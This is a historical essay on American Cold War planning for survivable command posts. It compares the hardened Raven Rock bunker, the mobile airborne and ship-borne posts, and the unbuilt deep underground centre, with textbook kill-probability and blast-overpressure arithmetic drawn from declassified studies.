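# Mobile versus fixed hardened command posts in Cold War survivability planning

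## What a command post was for and how an attacker could destroy it

A command post is a place or vehicle from which leaders or their staff receive warning, make decisions and send orders to forces. During the Cold War, planners in nuclear-armed states had to assume that an enemy would aim some of its first warheads at these posts, so they looked for ways to keep at least one working. Hardening means building a site to withstand nearby explosions. Engineers usually state a site's hardness as the blast overpressure it can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). Mobility means moving a post so that the attacker cannot predict its location or find it in time. Dispersal means spreading people or functions over many places so that a small attack cannot destroy them all. From the 1950s on, the United States tried all three, with bunkers, aircraft, ships and plans for shelters thousands of feet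 underground. Britain and the Soviet Union had their own versions.

Much of the American record comes from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, which Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) wrote for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The study stayed classified until the early 1990s.

### Why attack the leaders

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. Bombers, missiles and submarines that survive an attack but receive no order cannot retaliate, or at least not in the way their government intended. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, said that without communications "all I command is my desk".

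Leaders also present far fewer targets than the weapons they control. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told the White House that the loss of "a dozen or fewer sites" could well eliminate all high-level command of the strategic forces. Most of those sites had no blast protection, and none had enough. Little had improved by 1972, when, according to Wainstein and colleagues, the Pentagon's telecommunications chief reported that less than one percent of Soviet strategic forces could stop the order to fire from reaching 80 percent of American strategic forces. Spending about $4 billion over five to ten years might raise the share of Soviet forces needed to 10 percent and reduce the share of American forces cut off to 50 percent.

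Disabling a country's command still takes far fewer warheads than destroying its nuclear forces. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys most American nuclear weapons, which sit in hundreds of silos, on bombers and on hidden submarines. They estimate that a decapitation attack, which disables a country's forces by killing its leaders or cutting them off, would take as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, if the warheads arrived with almost no warning. Given the warning that an ordinary missile attack allows, they think an attacker could not be confident of preventing retaliation.

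The Cold War numbers also warrant some caution because they are American estimates of what Soviet weapons could do, made by people whose job was to find weaknesses. Burr (2012), in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, points out that little is known about actual Soviet targeting plans, and that Soviet missile submarines in the Atlantic were themselves exposed to American anti-submarine forces.

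In 1960 and 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, proposed something like giving the forces their orders in advance. Surviving commanders would carry out an agreed response once their instruments showed that an attack had passed an agreed threshold. The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) had already identified problems with this idea. In an all-out attack, the commanders who held the instructions were about as likely to die as the president. In a smaller attack, they might misread what was happening, or the president might want to change the instructions and have no way to do so. Wainstein and colleagues report that no such doctrine was issued in the 1960s, although a president could always have left secret instructions. Without advance orders, someone still had to decide whether to retaliate, and that required a command post that survived.

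### From hours of warning to minutes

Leaders could hope to have time to move before a bomber attack. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across northern Canada, could give several hours' notice of approaching aircraft, and the emergency posts of the 1950s reflected an assumption of at least three hours' warning. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) cut tactical warning, meaning notice that an enemy has launched an attack, to minutes. Planners expected 15 to 25 minutes from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose first radar station began operating at Thule, Greenland, in September 1960. The protected sites outside Washington were some 30 minutes away by helicopter, so a president who left at the first alarm would still have been in the air when the warheads landed.

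The alarm could also be false. On 5 October 1960 the Thule radar picked up echoes from the moon, and the system registered them as a possible missile threat. Nobody acted on the alarm. Power and some other SAC commanders doubted that the United States would ever launch missiles without definite proof of an attack, which would take time to get.

Submarine-launched missiles increased the threat. In 1968 WSEG judged that the Soviet Union could kill the president, the vice president and 14 other successors within five or six minutes of the first launch. Ten years later the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers quoted by Burr, concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the warheads arrived or try to escape, "but not both".

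An ICBM attack today would leave little more time to respond. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, satellites detect the launch after about one minute. The president learns of it between the fourth and ninth minutes and gets a briefing on the options by the tenth, about when ground radars confirm the attack. Deliberation can last until about the seventeenth minute, and the warheads explode at around the thirtieth.

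### The least a command post had to do

If there were only minutes to work with, it made sense to ask how little a command post could get away with doing. Planners around 1960 arrived at three functions:

- decide whether the situation warranted retaliation;
- select the appropriate response from plans prepared beforehand;
- send a short execution message to all the strategic forces.

These needed neither a large staff nor much equipment, so they could fit inside a vehicle. The Pentagon's war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, fixed targets, weapons, tactics and timing in advance, so a brief "go code" was enough to set it in motion. Once an authentic order had gone out, there was no way to stop the attack.

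Kennedy's officials called this "spasm war" and asked for a choice of responses and for control that would last until the fighting ended. By about 1970, discussion of limited nuclear war had made the list of duties much longer. Leaders would have to launch selective attacks, know which American targets had been hit and how badly, keep control of the remaining forces, deal with third countries, and negotiate an end to the war.

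Work like that takes staff, data and floor space. The Pentagon's command centre grew from about 7,000 square feet in 1962 to some 30,000 later in the decade. It also takes endurance, which is how long a command post can work without outside supply, repair or a base. A post that only has to send the go code needs to outlast the first strike by a few minutes, but one that has to manage and end a war may need to last for weeks. Much of the disagreement over bunkers and aircraft was about which of these jobs the post had to do. A government review in late 1969 found that the posts with the required capability would not survive, and that those able to survive had limited capability.

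### The National Military Command System

The American answer was to have several kinds of command post at once. A task force under Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, delivered a plan for this in November 1961. The plan tied together posts that the services had already built or planned and, according to Pearson (2000) in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, contained no radically new ideas. McNamara approved the four-part National Military Command System in February 1962, directed on 2 June that it go into operation, and issued a detailed directive in October.

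| Part | Location | How it was meant to survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Military Command Center | The Pentagon | It was not: the centre had no hardening and would work for as long as it lasted |
| Alternate National Military Command Center | Under Raven Rock, a mountain in southern Pennsylvania | Hardening |
| National Emergency Command Post Afloat | Navy ships in Chesapeake Bay and nearby coastal waters | Mobility |
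| National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP) | Aircraft at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington | Mobility, once in the air |

Communications linked the four command posts so that any of them could take over from the others. The Pentagon centre handled daily business and crises and could send the first orders. The underground alternate had room for the staff and records needed during and after an attack, while the ships and aircraft carried the bare minimum. Wainstein and colleagues judge that each part was vulnerable, but that together they gave a reasonable chance of at least one surviving and raised the number of weapons an attacker would have to use. The system could not guarantee that a president would be in any of them. National leaders had never moved to one in a crisis, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

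### Absorbing the blast

Around 1970 a Pentagon official said that the underground alternate command post "absorbs" a nuclear blast, while a planned new airborne post "avoids" it. The chance of survival has to be calculated differently for each, and "survivable" means little without those calculations. Pearson complains that the word was often little more than a slogan, since nobody could be against it. A more useful measure is how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy the post.

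For a fixed target, two distances matter. The lethal radius is the distance from an explosion within which a given target is destroyed. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads are expected to land. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the probability p that one warhead destroys its target:

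p = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and p is 50 percent, by the definition of CEP. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and p rises to 94 percent; if it is half the CEP, p drops to 16 percent. The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly in all directions. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the Naval Postgraduate School, warns that it is approximate at best when a weapon's errors are much larger along its line of flight than to the side.

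Missiles also fail. Call R the reliability, the probability that a missile and its warhead work at all. One launched warhead then destroys the target with probability Rp and leaves it standing with probability 1 − Rp. If n warheads succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of them destroys the target is

1 − (1 − Rp)^n

With R at 0.7, an attacker who wants 90 percent confidence needs six warheads if p is 50 percent and three if p is 94 percent.

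What sets the lethal radius is the yield of the warhead and the hardness of the target. For a nuclear explosion at ground level, Snyder uses this approximation for the peak overpressure in psi:

overpressure = 3300·Y/r³ + 192·(Y/r³)^½

Here Y is the yield in megatons and r is the distance from the explosion in thousands of feet. Yield appears only in the combination Y/r³, so doubling the distance at which a given overpressure occurs requires eight times the yield. More generally, the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield.

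This is why accuracy matters much more than explosive power. Doubling the yield multiplies the lethal radius by about 1.26 and the exponent in the kill formula by about 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies the exponent by 4. If a warhead starts with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, doubling the yield raises that chance to 67 percent, and halving the CEP raises it to 94 percent. An attacker would need eight times the yield to get the same result as halving the CEP.

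The lethal radius also shrinks only with roughly the cube root of a bunker's hardness, which limits what the defender gains from hardening. By the same approximation, a one-megaton explosion destroys a 100-psi bunker from about 3,600 feet and a 1,000-psi bunker from about 1,500 feet, so ten times the hardness cuts the lethal radius by a little more than half. At these pressures, the defender needs roughly eight times the hardness to offset a halving of the attacker's CEP.

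The model is rough. Real structures have no single breaking point, because a larger weapon's blast lasts longer and can destroy a structure that would survive the same overpressure from a smaller weapon. Soil and groundwater also differ from site to site. Snyder still considers the model a good approximation for missile silos if the hardness figure is adjusted for yield. It probably overstates the survivability of command posts, which have to be able to send orders after an attack. WSEG noted in 1960 that the first weapon to arrive would in many cases destroy a post's communications even if the installation itself survived.

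### Being somewhere else

With a moving target the attacker's main difficulty is ignorance of where it is. Suppose a command post leaves a known point at speed v, in a direction the attacker cannot guess, and travels for time t before the warheads arrive. It can be anywhere in a circle of radius vt, whose area is π(vt)². A warhead of lethal radius r covers an area of πr². A barrage attack, which covers with explosions the whole area in which a mobile target might be, therefore needs roughly

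(vt/r)² warheads.

If the post can travel ten times the lethal radius, the barrage takes about 100 warheads, and doubling either the post's speed or its travel time raises that to about 400. An attacker who sends only 25 of the 100 has about a one-in-four chance of hitting the post. The actual number needed is somewhat higher because the lethal circles must overlap to cover the whole area, which adds at least a fifth, and because some missiles will fail. Missile accuracy (CEP) hardly matters, since the attacker has no particular point to aim at.

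The disadvantage of mobility is a larger r, because vehicles withstand much less blast than bunkers. A one-megaton explosion has to come within 3,600 feet of a 100-psi bunker to destroy it, but it can destroy a vehicle that fails at 5 psi from almost 14,000 feet away, so it covers about fifteen times the area.

The formula's result also depends heavily on t, the time since the attacker last knew the post's position. For an aircraft on ground alert, ready to take off within minutes, t is zero until it leaves the runway, and until then it is a fixed target with very little hardness. The circle may also stop growing if the post has to keep to roads, a bay or a regular flight path. WSEG warned in 1972 that the wartime orbit of SAC's airborne command post was small enough to make a barrage look attractive. If the attacker sights the post again while it is moving, t shrinks to the time needed to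 pass on the new position, re-aim a missile and fly it there.

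## Raven Rock: the hardened alternate to the Pentagon

The United States built a bunker for its wartime commanders years before it had a mobile national command post. In September 1946 a Senate committee chairman asked Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, to have the services study how to make the country as invulnerable to attack as possible. By May 1948 the Joint Chiefs had decided that they needed a protected joint command post. President Truman approved an alternate site in January 1950, and in May planners chose Fort Ritchie, an Army post in Maryland. That spring the project became the Alternate Joint Communication Center, a name less suggestive of a headquarters. Wainstein and colleagues suspect that the services did not really want a single command post.

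Fort Ritchie housed offices and support on the surface. The operations rooms, completed in 1953, were under Raven Rock, across the state line in Pennsylvania. Sturm (1966), in *The Air Force and the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, 1961-1965*, puts the distance from the Pentagon at 50 miles.

For its first eight years the centre had no standing command staff. Under the plan, the president would declare an alert, the Joint Chiefs would open the site, and teams from each service would leave the Pentagon for it. In 1952 the Air Force asked for a small permanent crew but was turned down. The rules for opening the centre later loosened. From 1955 an air defence warning opened it automatically, and from 1957 the Joint Chiefs could open it before an emergency if they saw the need. Sturm remarks that each change improved the odds of getting people there in time but could not guarantee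 it. The Joint Chiefs finally agreed to a permanent staff in October 1960. A year later five battle staffs based in Washington began taking turns at the site, as part of an organisation of 228 people.

### Who would get a place

The planners of 1954 could make the scheme look workable only by assuming ample warning and quick presidential decisions. They then spent much of their time dividing up floor space. The secretary of defense's office and the Joint Chiefs shared a quarter, the Army and the Air Force had a quarter each, and the Navy and Marines split the rest.

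A disagreement about who would run a nuclear war lay behind the floor plans. The Joint Chiefs regarded Raven Rock as a combat centre. They thought that once the president had given the initial approval, the remaining decisions were military, and that every desk for a civilian displaced a needed officer. Most civilian agencies were supposed to go to High Point, another shelter in the Blue Ridge Mountains. But the decisions would be made wherever the president was, and a president at Raven Rock would want civilian advisers too. So would the secretary of defense, whose authority over operations a 1958 law had expanded.

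In 1960 President Eisenhower suggested giving the State Department some space at Raven Rock. His defense secretary, Thomas Gates, asked the Joint Chiefs to find room for it and for the White House. They answered that military requirements made this impossible, and Gates ordered them to do it anyway. More construction would have eased the problem, but most of the available money was for hardening. In January 1961 the Joint Chiefs submitted a plan for no more than 3,000 occupants. In May the director of their staff told them that the limit would be 2,200 until more building was done, and the services then worked out the smallest staffs they could manage with.

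By 1963 engineers had hardened Raven Rock to about 140 psi, and it could run sealed off for about 30 days. By the middle of the decade it had five buildings inside the mountain and room for 3,000 people. One of the buildings, finished in 1964, held the command centre and quarters for a president. Later work in the 1960s raised the hardness to 400 psi. Raven Rock stored the data behind the war plan and had computers for tracking forces and assessing damage. Its links to the Pentagon were meant to let it take over at once.

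Staffing was still contentious in 1963. The Air Force and the Joint Staff wanted full crews at both the Pentagon centre and Raven Rock, while the Army and Navy wanted only small emergency teams in quiet periods. The compromise was a crew able to support the direction of the forces, "less the ability to terminate hostilities". Raven Rock was built to last a month, but it would not normally have had the staff to help end a war.

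### WSEG Report 50

In 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) produced a damaging assessment of the arrangement. Its Report 50 examined the strategic forces planned for 1964 to 1967, and the part on command came out in September, ahead of the rest. WSEG assumed that the first wave of a Soviet attack would consist only of ballistic missiles, some of them aimed at the leadership, the systems for controlling nuclear forces and the communications between them. A president would have between zero and 15 minutes to decide, and would have the full 15 only if every part of the warning system worked perfectly and the Soviets made no effective use of sabotage or submarine missiles.

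The Soviets would have to attack 14 installations to destroy all the higher command, from the president down to the commanders of nuclear forces and their designated alternates. WSEG estimated that some 35 ICBMs would give them a better than 90 percent probability of success. Eight of the 14 installations sat beside bomber or missile targets that the Soviets would presumably be attacking anyway. The other six added only five aiming points, which 7 to 11 additional weapons would cover.

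WSEG also worked out how many missiles an attacker would need to destroy each site from which a top-level decision could come. The figures below assume 8-megaton warheads on missiles with a reliability of 0.7, and each gives at least a 90 percent probability of destroying the site in that row. The last column is inferred from the other figures and is not WSEG's.

| Site | CEP 2 nautical miles | CEP 1 | CEP 0.5 | Inferred lethal radius (nautical miles) |
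| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House and Joint War Room (in the Pentagon) | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Camp David | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1.15 |
| Raven Rock | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| High Point | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Total | 43 | 15 | 9 | |

An attacker who sent 15 missiles with a CEP of one mile would have only about a 66 percent chance of destroying everything on the list, because the four separate 90 percent chances must be multiplied together.

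The inferred radii are the values that reproduce WSEG's numbers in the kill-probability formula. For Raven Rock, suppose that the lethal radius is 2 nautical miles:

- With a CEP of 2, a working warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the site. Multiplying by the reliability of 0.7 gives 35 percent per missile launched. Five missiles reach 88 percent and six reach 92 percent, so the attacker needs six.
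- With a CEP of 1, the chance for a working warhead rises to 94 percent, or 66 percent per missile launched. Two missiles fall just short at 88 percent, so the attacker needs three.
- With a CEP of 0.5, a working warhead is practically certain to destroy the site, and the chance per missile launched is simply the reliability, 70 percent. Two missiles give 91 percent.

Any radius between about 1.87 and 2.08 nautical miles gives the same three answers. In the last case, the attacker sends a second missile only because the first might malfunction, so better accuracy would not reduce the number below two.

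Raven Rock is the easiest target in the table, which is odd. By the standard overpressure formula, which Snyder uses, an 8-megaton explosion at ground level produces only about 28 psi at 2 nautical miles, which seems too low to destroy rooms inside a mountain. WSEG may have counted the centre as lost once its antennas or the facilities at Fort Ritchie were gone, but that is a guess.

The same calculation, for the same warhead and 90 percent standard, gives a rough estimate of how much the later hardening helped.

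| Hardness | Lethal radius (nautical miles) | CEP 2 | CEP 1 | CEP 0.5 | CEP 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 28 psi (inferred, 1960) | 2.0 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 140 psi (1963) | 1.04 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 400 psi (later 1960s) | 0.70 | 39 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Hardening the site meant that destroying it took more than six times as many missiles if they typically missed by two miles, but only twice as many if they missed by half a mile. At a quarter of a mile, hardening made no difference. Even these figures overstate the bunker's protection if its antennas were less hardened than its rooms. Improvements in missile accuracy similarly eroded the protection of the air defence centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado.

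WSEG concluded that hardening a small number of fixed centres "does not promise a high confidence solution" against the missiles expected by the mid-1960s. It found that four such centres were little more likely to survive than one. It also had little faith in any alternate without people of real authority on duty at all times, which in 1960 ruled out both Raven Rock and High Point.

*Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31* (Chapla, 1961) forwarded the report's summary to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. In the summary, WSEG also expected the missile warning radars to give good notice only of attacks above a threshold of between 2 and 15 ICBMs. The force needed to destroy the few protected command sites might be smaller than that. The nine missiles in the table's last total fall inside this range, so the radars might have given no useful alarm.

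The arrangements for replacing a dead president were no better. Each person in the line of succession had a telephone number that connected to the Joint War Room in the Pentagon. The system would work only if the war room and its circuits survived whatever had killed the president. If they did, the first calls might come from people far down the list while nobody knew what had happened to those above them. WSEG pointed out that a single mid-ranking officer on duty might end up choosing who held presidential authority. Apart from the president, only the vice president received full briefings.

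### The coupled system

WSEG concluded that mobility could provide the high confidence that hardening could not. A ship, a train or possibly something smaller had enough room for the people and equipment needed during an attack, but not for the work of the days before one. WSEG therefore proposed a Coupled Command System. Several fixed centres, much like the existing ones, would handle peacetime and crisis business. One or more mobile centres would be manned continuously and connected to the fixed ones by communications and by sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Command would pass to a mobile centre only on conclusive evidence that the fixed sites had been attacked and put out of action.

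According to the summary that Chapla forwarded, using a mobile post could raise the number of weapons needed to interrupt command "by factors of several hundreds or more". The increase would depend on the size of the area in which the post could hide. An 8-megaton warhead can destroy a vehicle that fails at 5 psi from about 4.5 nautical miles away, so it covers about 65 square nautical miles. For an attacker to need even 300 such warheads, the vehicle would have to be equally likely to be anywhere in an area of more than 19,000 square nautical miles.

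The proposal also depended on having people aboard at all times with enough political and military authority to order a nuclear attack. This would mean keeping someone empowered to act for the president permanently on a ship or a train. If that proved infeasible, WSEG wanted a retaliation doctrine agreed in advance. No such doctrine appeared in the 1960s, so the system McNamara approved in 1962 had the fixed and mobile posts WSEG wanted but no assurance that someone entitled to give the order would be at one of them.

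McNamara heard all this from the WSEG team at a briefing on 26 January 1961, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. He sent his own warning to the White House shortly afterward.

### Hard sites first, or mobile ones?

The Air Force agreed that the country needed mobile posts, and it was about to propose an airborne one for the president. But while WSEG held that a soft mobile centre was more likely to survive than a hardened fixed one, the Air Force wanted to rely mainly on hardened sites and keep mobile centres as a backup. It argued that the Soviets could not knock out the command structure in a single attack if the country had both.

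The bunker could hold a large staff, their records and their computers, in enough comfort for people to think clearly over several weeks. A mobile post of the time could do little more than choose from prepared plans and transmit a short order. But a fixed site needed expensive protection, duplicates elsewhere in case that protection failed, and communications to connect them all. The Soviets could offset much of this by building more accurate missiles.

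Without nuclear tests, nobody could determine how well hardening would work. Sturm recounts that in March 1960 Acting Secretary of Defense James Douglas rejected an Air Force plan to put air defence command posts underground, partly because of the expense and partly because he doubted they would survive even there.

WSEG had the better argument on survival alone, at least for a mobile post that was already moving when the attack began. But WSEG had never claimed that a ship or a train could replace the fixed centres before an attack, so the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Much of their remaining disagreement depended on whether the post had only to order retaliation or also to direct a long war, which no mobile post could do in 1961. The Kennedy administration funded both approaches that year, when McNamara approved money to harden Raven Rock further and to convert a cruiser and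 several tanker aircraft into command posts.

### Why a president would probably not go there

None of this was much use to a president who stayed in Washington. As early as 1954, the Joint Chiefs expected Eisenhower to remain there until an emergency developed and then probably go to Camp David first, and they planned to stay close to him. The leaders for whom Raven Rock was built thus planned to go there only late in a crisis, which would be too late once missiles had replaced bombers.

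For a time the official doctrine was that a president would manage a crisis from Washington and move to Raven Rock when nuclear war threatened. Staff rehearsed the journey regularly and got better at it. Wainstein and colleagues write that, during the same period, more and more officials came to think no president would give up control of a real crisis for half an hour to travel to a known target that a few warheads could destroy.

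The first assumption of a mid-1960s Pentagon study was that a president was extremely unlikely to leave the Washington area in a crisis. According to the study, he would occupy a protected centre only if he could manage the crisis there as well as from the White House Cabinet Room, and Raven Rock was unsuitable for him in an intense crisis or the opening stage of a general war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965) objected in a memorandum to McNamara that the study undervalued the site. They argued that it could bring a president, the principal advisers and their military staff together much more effectively than Camp David could, and that it could support leaders aboard the airborne post after Washington was destroyed. They also thought it would be the best place to run the later part of a war, and that it made sense to run the earlier part there too, since nobody would be able to tell exactly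 where one ended and the other began.

Those are good reasons for having a well-equipped staff outside Washington, but the first and last depend on the mountain surviving the opening attack, and by the end of the decade few people would promise that. The Pentagon's telecommunications chief compared Raven Rock with a larger airborne post then under discussion. He advised that Raven Rock could not survive an attack by the SS-9, the Soviet Union's heaviest ICBM, and that even a submarine-launched missile could cut its outside communications. He worried that further improvements would make the site so comfortable that leaders would prefer it to the aircraft, a choice that "would guarantee suicide". He did not want to close it, only to keep it from being more tempting than the airborne post.

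In 1969 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the centre onto standby to save money, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued against even that. Wainstein and colleagues observe that no one was willing to abandon it, because some protection still seemed prudent, whatever the calculations showed, and no aircraft or ship could hold as many people or as much information. In 1972, where their history ends, Raven Rock was still the official alternate to the Pentagon, though they did not think it a very likely one.

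## The shelters planned 3,500 feet underground

Raven Rock's hardening lost its value as Soviet missiles grew more accurate, because the site could not survive a close hit. In the early 1960s the Pentagon planned, but never built, two shelters deep enough to survive a direct hit. If a shelter can withstand a warhead exploding directly overhead, the attacker's CEP does not affect whether it survives the first warhead. The Deep Underground Command Center would have protected the president and his advisers in Washington, and the Deep Underground Support Center would have done the computing for SAC's airborne command post.

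### A shelter within reach

Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, presented the Washington project to McNamara in January 1962. He thought the planned National Military Command System was the best available for the near future, but he doubted that anyone authorized to give orders would be aboard the ships or aircraft when a surprise attack came. Leaders could reach a centre under Washington quickly, and one of them might already be there. Hitch suggested that McNamara could work in the centre for a day every week or two.

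In a draft memorandum to Kennedy dated 7 November 1963, McNamara's office used travel times to argue for the shelters. The War Zone's *The Pentagon's Plan To Build A Secret Super Command Bunker* gives the memorandum's figures, and the table adds the helicopter trip to Raven Rock.

| Command post | Time for leaders in Washington to reach safety |
| --- | --- |
| Deep Underground Command Center | 10 minutes to a protected depth, 15 to the centre itself |
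| Aircraft at Andrews | 10 to 15 minutes to take off, then 10 to get clear of a 50-megaton explosion |
| Raven Rock | About 30 minutes |
| Ships | 30 to 60 minutes |

According to the memorandum, the times for the ships and aircraft exceeded the longest warning planners could expect. The memorandum also estimated that six to ten 10-megaton weapons would probably eliminate all the existing fixed posts.

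Lifts would run down from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to tunnels leading to the centre. A president could go down without visibly leaving Washington, which removed much of the reluctance to evacuate during a crisis. But even ten minutes was too long if submarine missiles could arrive in five or six. Against such an attack, the centre would help only if a successor was already inside, as Hitch suggested.

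McNamara's office offered two sizes of shelter. An "austere" version would hold 50 people in 10,000 square feet and cost $110 million, while a "moderate" one would hold 300 people in 100,000 square feet and cost $310 million. Either could run sealed off for 30 days and would make Raven Rock redundant. Wainstein and colleagues give $310 million as the price of the austere version, but they seem to have mixed the two up. The November 1963 estimate gave that figure for the 300-person version, as did the Joint Chiefs two months later.

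### Would 3,500 feet have been enough?

Accounts differ on what the centre, planned at a depth of about 3,500 feet, was supposed to survive. The War Zone gives multiple hits by weapons of 100 to 200 megatons exploding on the surface, while *The Nation's Cockpit* (2012), an account of the project on the history blog Atomic Skies, gives 200 to 300 megatons. Both also include weapons of up to 100 megatons that penetrate 70 to 100 feet into the ground before exploding. The largest bomb ever tested had a yield of about 50 megatons.

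At that depth the main danger is the shock wave in the rock, which can collapse a tunnel or break pieces off its ceiling. Atomic Skies made a rough check using two American nuclear tests in granite, Hard Hat in 1962 and Piledriver in 1966. Most of the test tunnels collapsed at peak pressures of 1 to 1.5 kilobars (a kilobar is about 14,500 psi), but some very strong ones survived 3 to 4 kilobars.

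The distance at which a given pressure occurs grows with the 0.3 power of the yield multiplied by a coupling factor, which measures how much of the energy enters the ground. Atomic Skies uses a factor of 100 for Hard Hat, which was fully buried, and 1 for an explosion on the surface. Hard Hat had a yield of 5 kilotons and produced 1 kilobar at about 450 feet, so for 300 megatons on the surface the distance is

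450 × (300,000 × 1 / (5 × 100))^0.3 ≈ 3,070 feet

A second estimate, based on a computer model of a 5.6-megaton explosion, puts the 1-kilobar depth at about 3,800 feet. Atomic Skies gives the model's starting depth as 350 feet, but the estimate is correct only if that figure is in metres. The centre would have been at roughly the depth where ordinary tunnels begin to fail, so its survival would have depended on a much stronger lining. For 100 megatons, the two methods give 1-kilobar depths of about 2,200 and 2,700 feet, which leaves some margin.

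Depth protects a shelter well against higher yields, but less well against repeated hits. If crater depth scales with yield to the power of 0.3, doubling the shelter's depth offsets a tenfold increase in yield. Atomic Skies estimates that a 300-megaton explosion would dig a crater 967 feet deep in granite, so four on exactly the same spot would break into the centre, and the shock from the second or third might destroy it before then.

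Penetrating weapons are also a serious problem because they transfer more of their energy into the ground. Raising the coupling factor from 1 to 100 would roughly quadruple the depth at which a given pressure occurs, and even part of that increase could let a warhead threaten the centre. Atomic Skies calls its own figures extremely tentative. The Pentagon's estimates of 5,000 to 10,000 psi of hardness were also theoretical, and some officials regarded them as speculation.

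### The Joint Chiefs' objections

On 10 January 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told McNamara that they could not justify the project as a military command centre.

They thought even the 300-person version was too small, because fighting a nuclear war would require more experienced people than that to do an enormous amount of work quickly. The 50-person version was "essentially a survival facility" that would probably have to expand to 300 places at once and would still be inadequate. Later in 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave figures of about 50 military staff and about 175 people for maintenance, communications, security and housekeeping. In the larger version, that would leave about 75 places for the president, his advisers and every civilian department.

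This objection is hard to reconcile with the Chiefs' support for the president's airborne post, which was more cramped than any other part of the system. In the same later memorandum, they used the airborne post's capability as the minimum standard for the deep centre. But the aircraft supplemented Raven Rock, which had 3,000 places, whereas the new centre would replace it.

The Chiefs also objected to the cost. The $310 million was over 36 percent of the roughly $860 million that the National Military Command System might receive over five years, and it covered little beyond construction, with communications equipment and support systems extra. Without new money, they expected to have to delay a new Pentagon command centre, limit improvements to the mobile posts and cut back communications. The budget was already tight. According to *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963*, McNamara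 had just held spending on command, control and communications to $158 million instead of $208 million.

The occupants might also have had trouble getting out. An attack would probably collapse the main lift shafts, so the design included tunnels to hardened exits farther away, but the Chiefs doubted that these would work after large weapons had hit Washington directly. With only 30 days of supplies, the occupants would need a way out, and the Chiefs expected leaders to stay only until they could move somewhere better suited to governing.

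Harold Brown, who ran Pentagon research, suspected another motive. Atomic Skies quotes him as saying that "the Chiefs probably aren't interested in having the civilian command survive". The memoranda of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give only limited support to that suspicion. In January 1964 they granted that a deep shelter could help protect the president, provided he could escape and communicate, and left civilian leaders to decide whether that was worth the price. By February 1965 the Chiefs were describing the centre as a potentially effective way to preserve the presidency "to an extent not now provided" by the existing posts.

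### The antenna problem

Their most serious objection concerned antennas, which they called the weakest link in a hardened communications system. Digging deeper would not help, because ordinary radio waves cannot pass through thousands of feet of rock. Messages would have to go by cable to a transmitter at or near the surface. The transmitter would be exposed to the blast that the rock kept away from the centre, and to the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics.

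A 100-megaton surface explosion produces 100 psi more than three miles away, by Snyder's approximation. Even an antenna hardened to 1,000 psi would have to be about 7,200 feet away to survive. The Chiefs reported limited progress in designing hardened antennas, so the main hope was to build redundant ones. These would have to be miles apart to keep one weapon from destroying several, and each would need a cable that could survive the ground shock.

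Engineers were also studying how to send radio signals through the earth itself, but the Chiefs said the research was not far enough along to predict whether it would work. The War Zone points out that extremely low frequency signals can be sent from largely buried antennas but carry very little information. That might be enough for a go code, but not for choosing among limited attacks or negotiating an end to the war, which were the main reasons for keeping a president alive underground with a staff.

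A command post still works after an attack only if its rooms survive and at least one usable communications link survives with them. If the rooms have a 95 percent chance of surviving, and there is a 20 percent chance that a link survives when they do, multiplying the two gives the post a 19 percent chance of being able to command anything. Rooms that were certain to survive would raise that only to 20 percent.

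Air Force planners had already faced this problem at much shallower sites. Berger (1964), in *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963*, recounts that Pentagon critics in 1960 accused the service of confusing a shelter's survival with that of a working centre. The Air Force then calculated that destroying four SAC control centres would take 81 nine-megaton weapons if the centres were hardened to at least 500 psi, but only 12 if they were not. Privately, its officials strongly doubted that the landlines connecting the hardened centres would survive.

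Sturm writes that leaders in the underground sites of the 1950s might have survived a bomber attack and then spent hours or days not knowing how the battle had ended, with no settled way to receive or answer an enemy's request for a ceasefire.

### The end of the Washington project

In December 1963, McNamara authorised planning for a 50-person centre that could be enlarged later. The House Armed Services Committee, which knew that the Joint Chiefs disliked the project, refused to pay for construction but later allowed $4 million for more planning in fiscal year 1966. According to Atomic Skies, McNamara reassigned the planners in March 1966.

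The War Zone quotes a later account by Spurgeon Keeny, the White House official who wrote the 1963 budget memorandum. Keeny recalled that President Johnson swore at length when he heard about the centre at a 1965 budget meeting, and said he had no intention of hiding in an expensive hole while Washington burned. Keeny also remembered the shelter as built to survive 20 megatons and house people for several months. Neither detail matches the 1963 plans, so his account may be unreliable on other points too.

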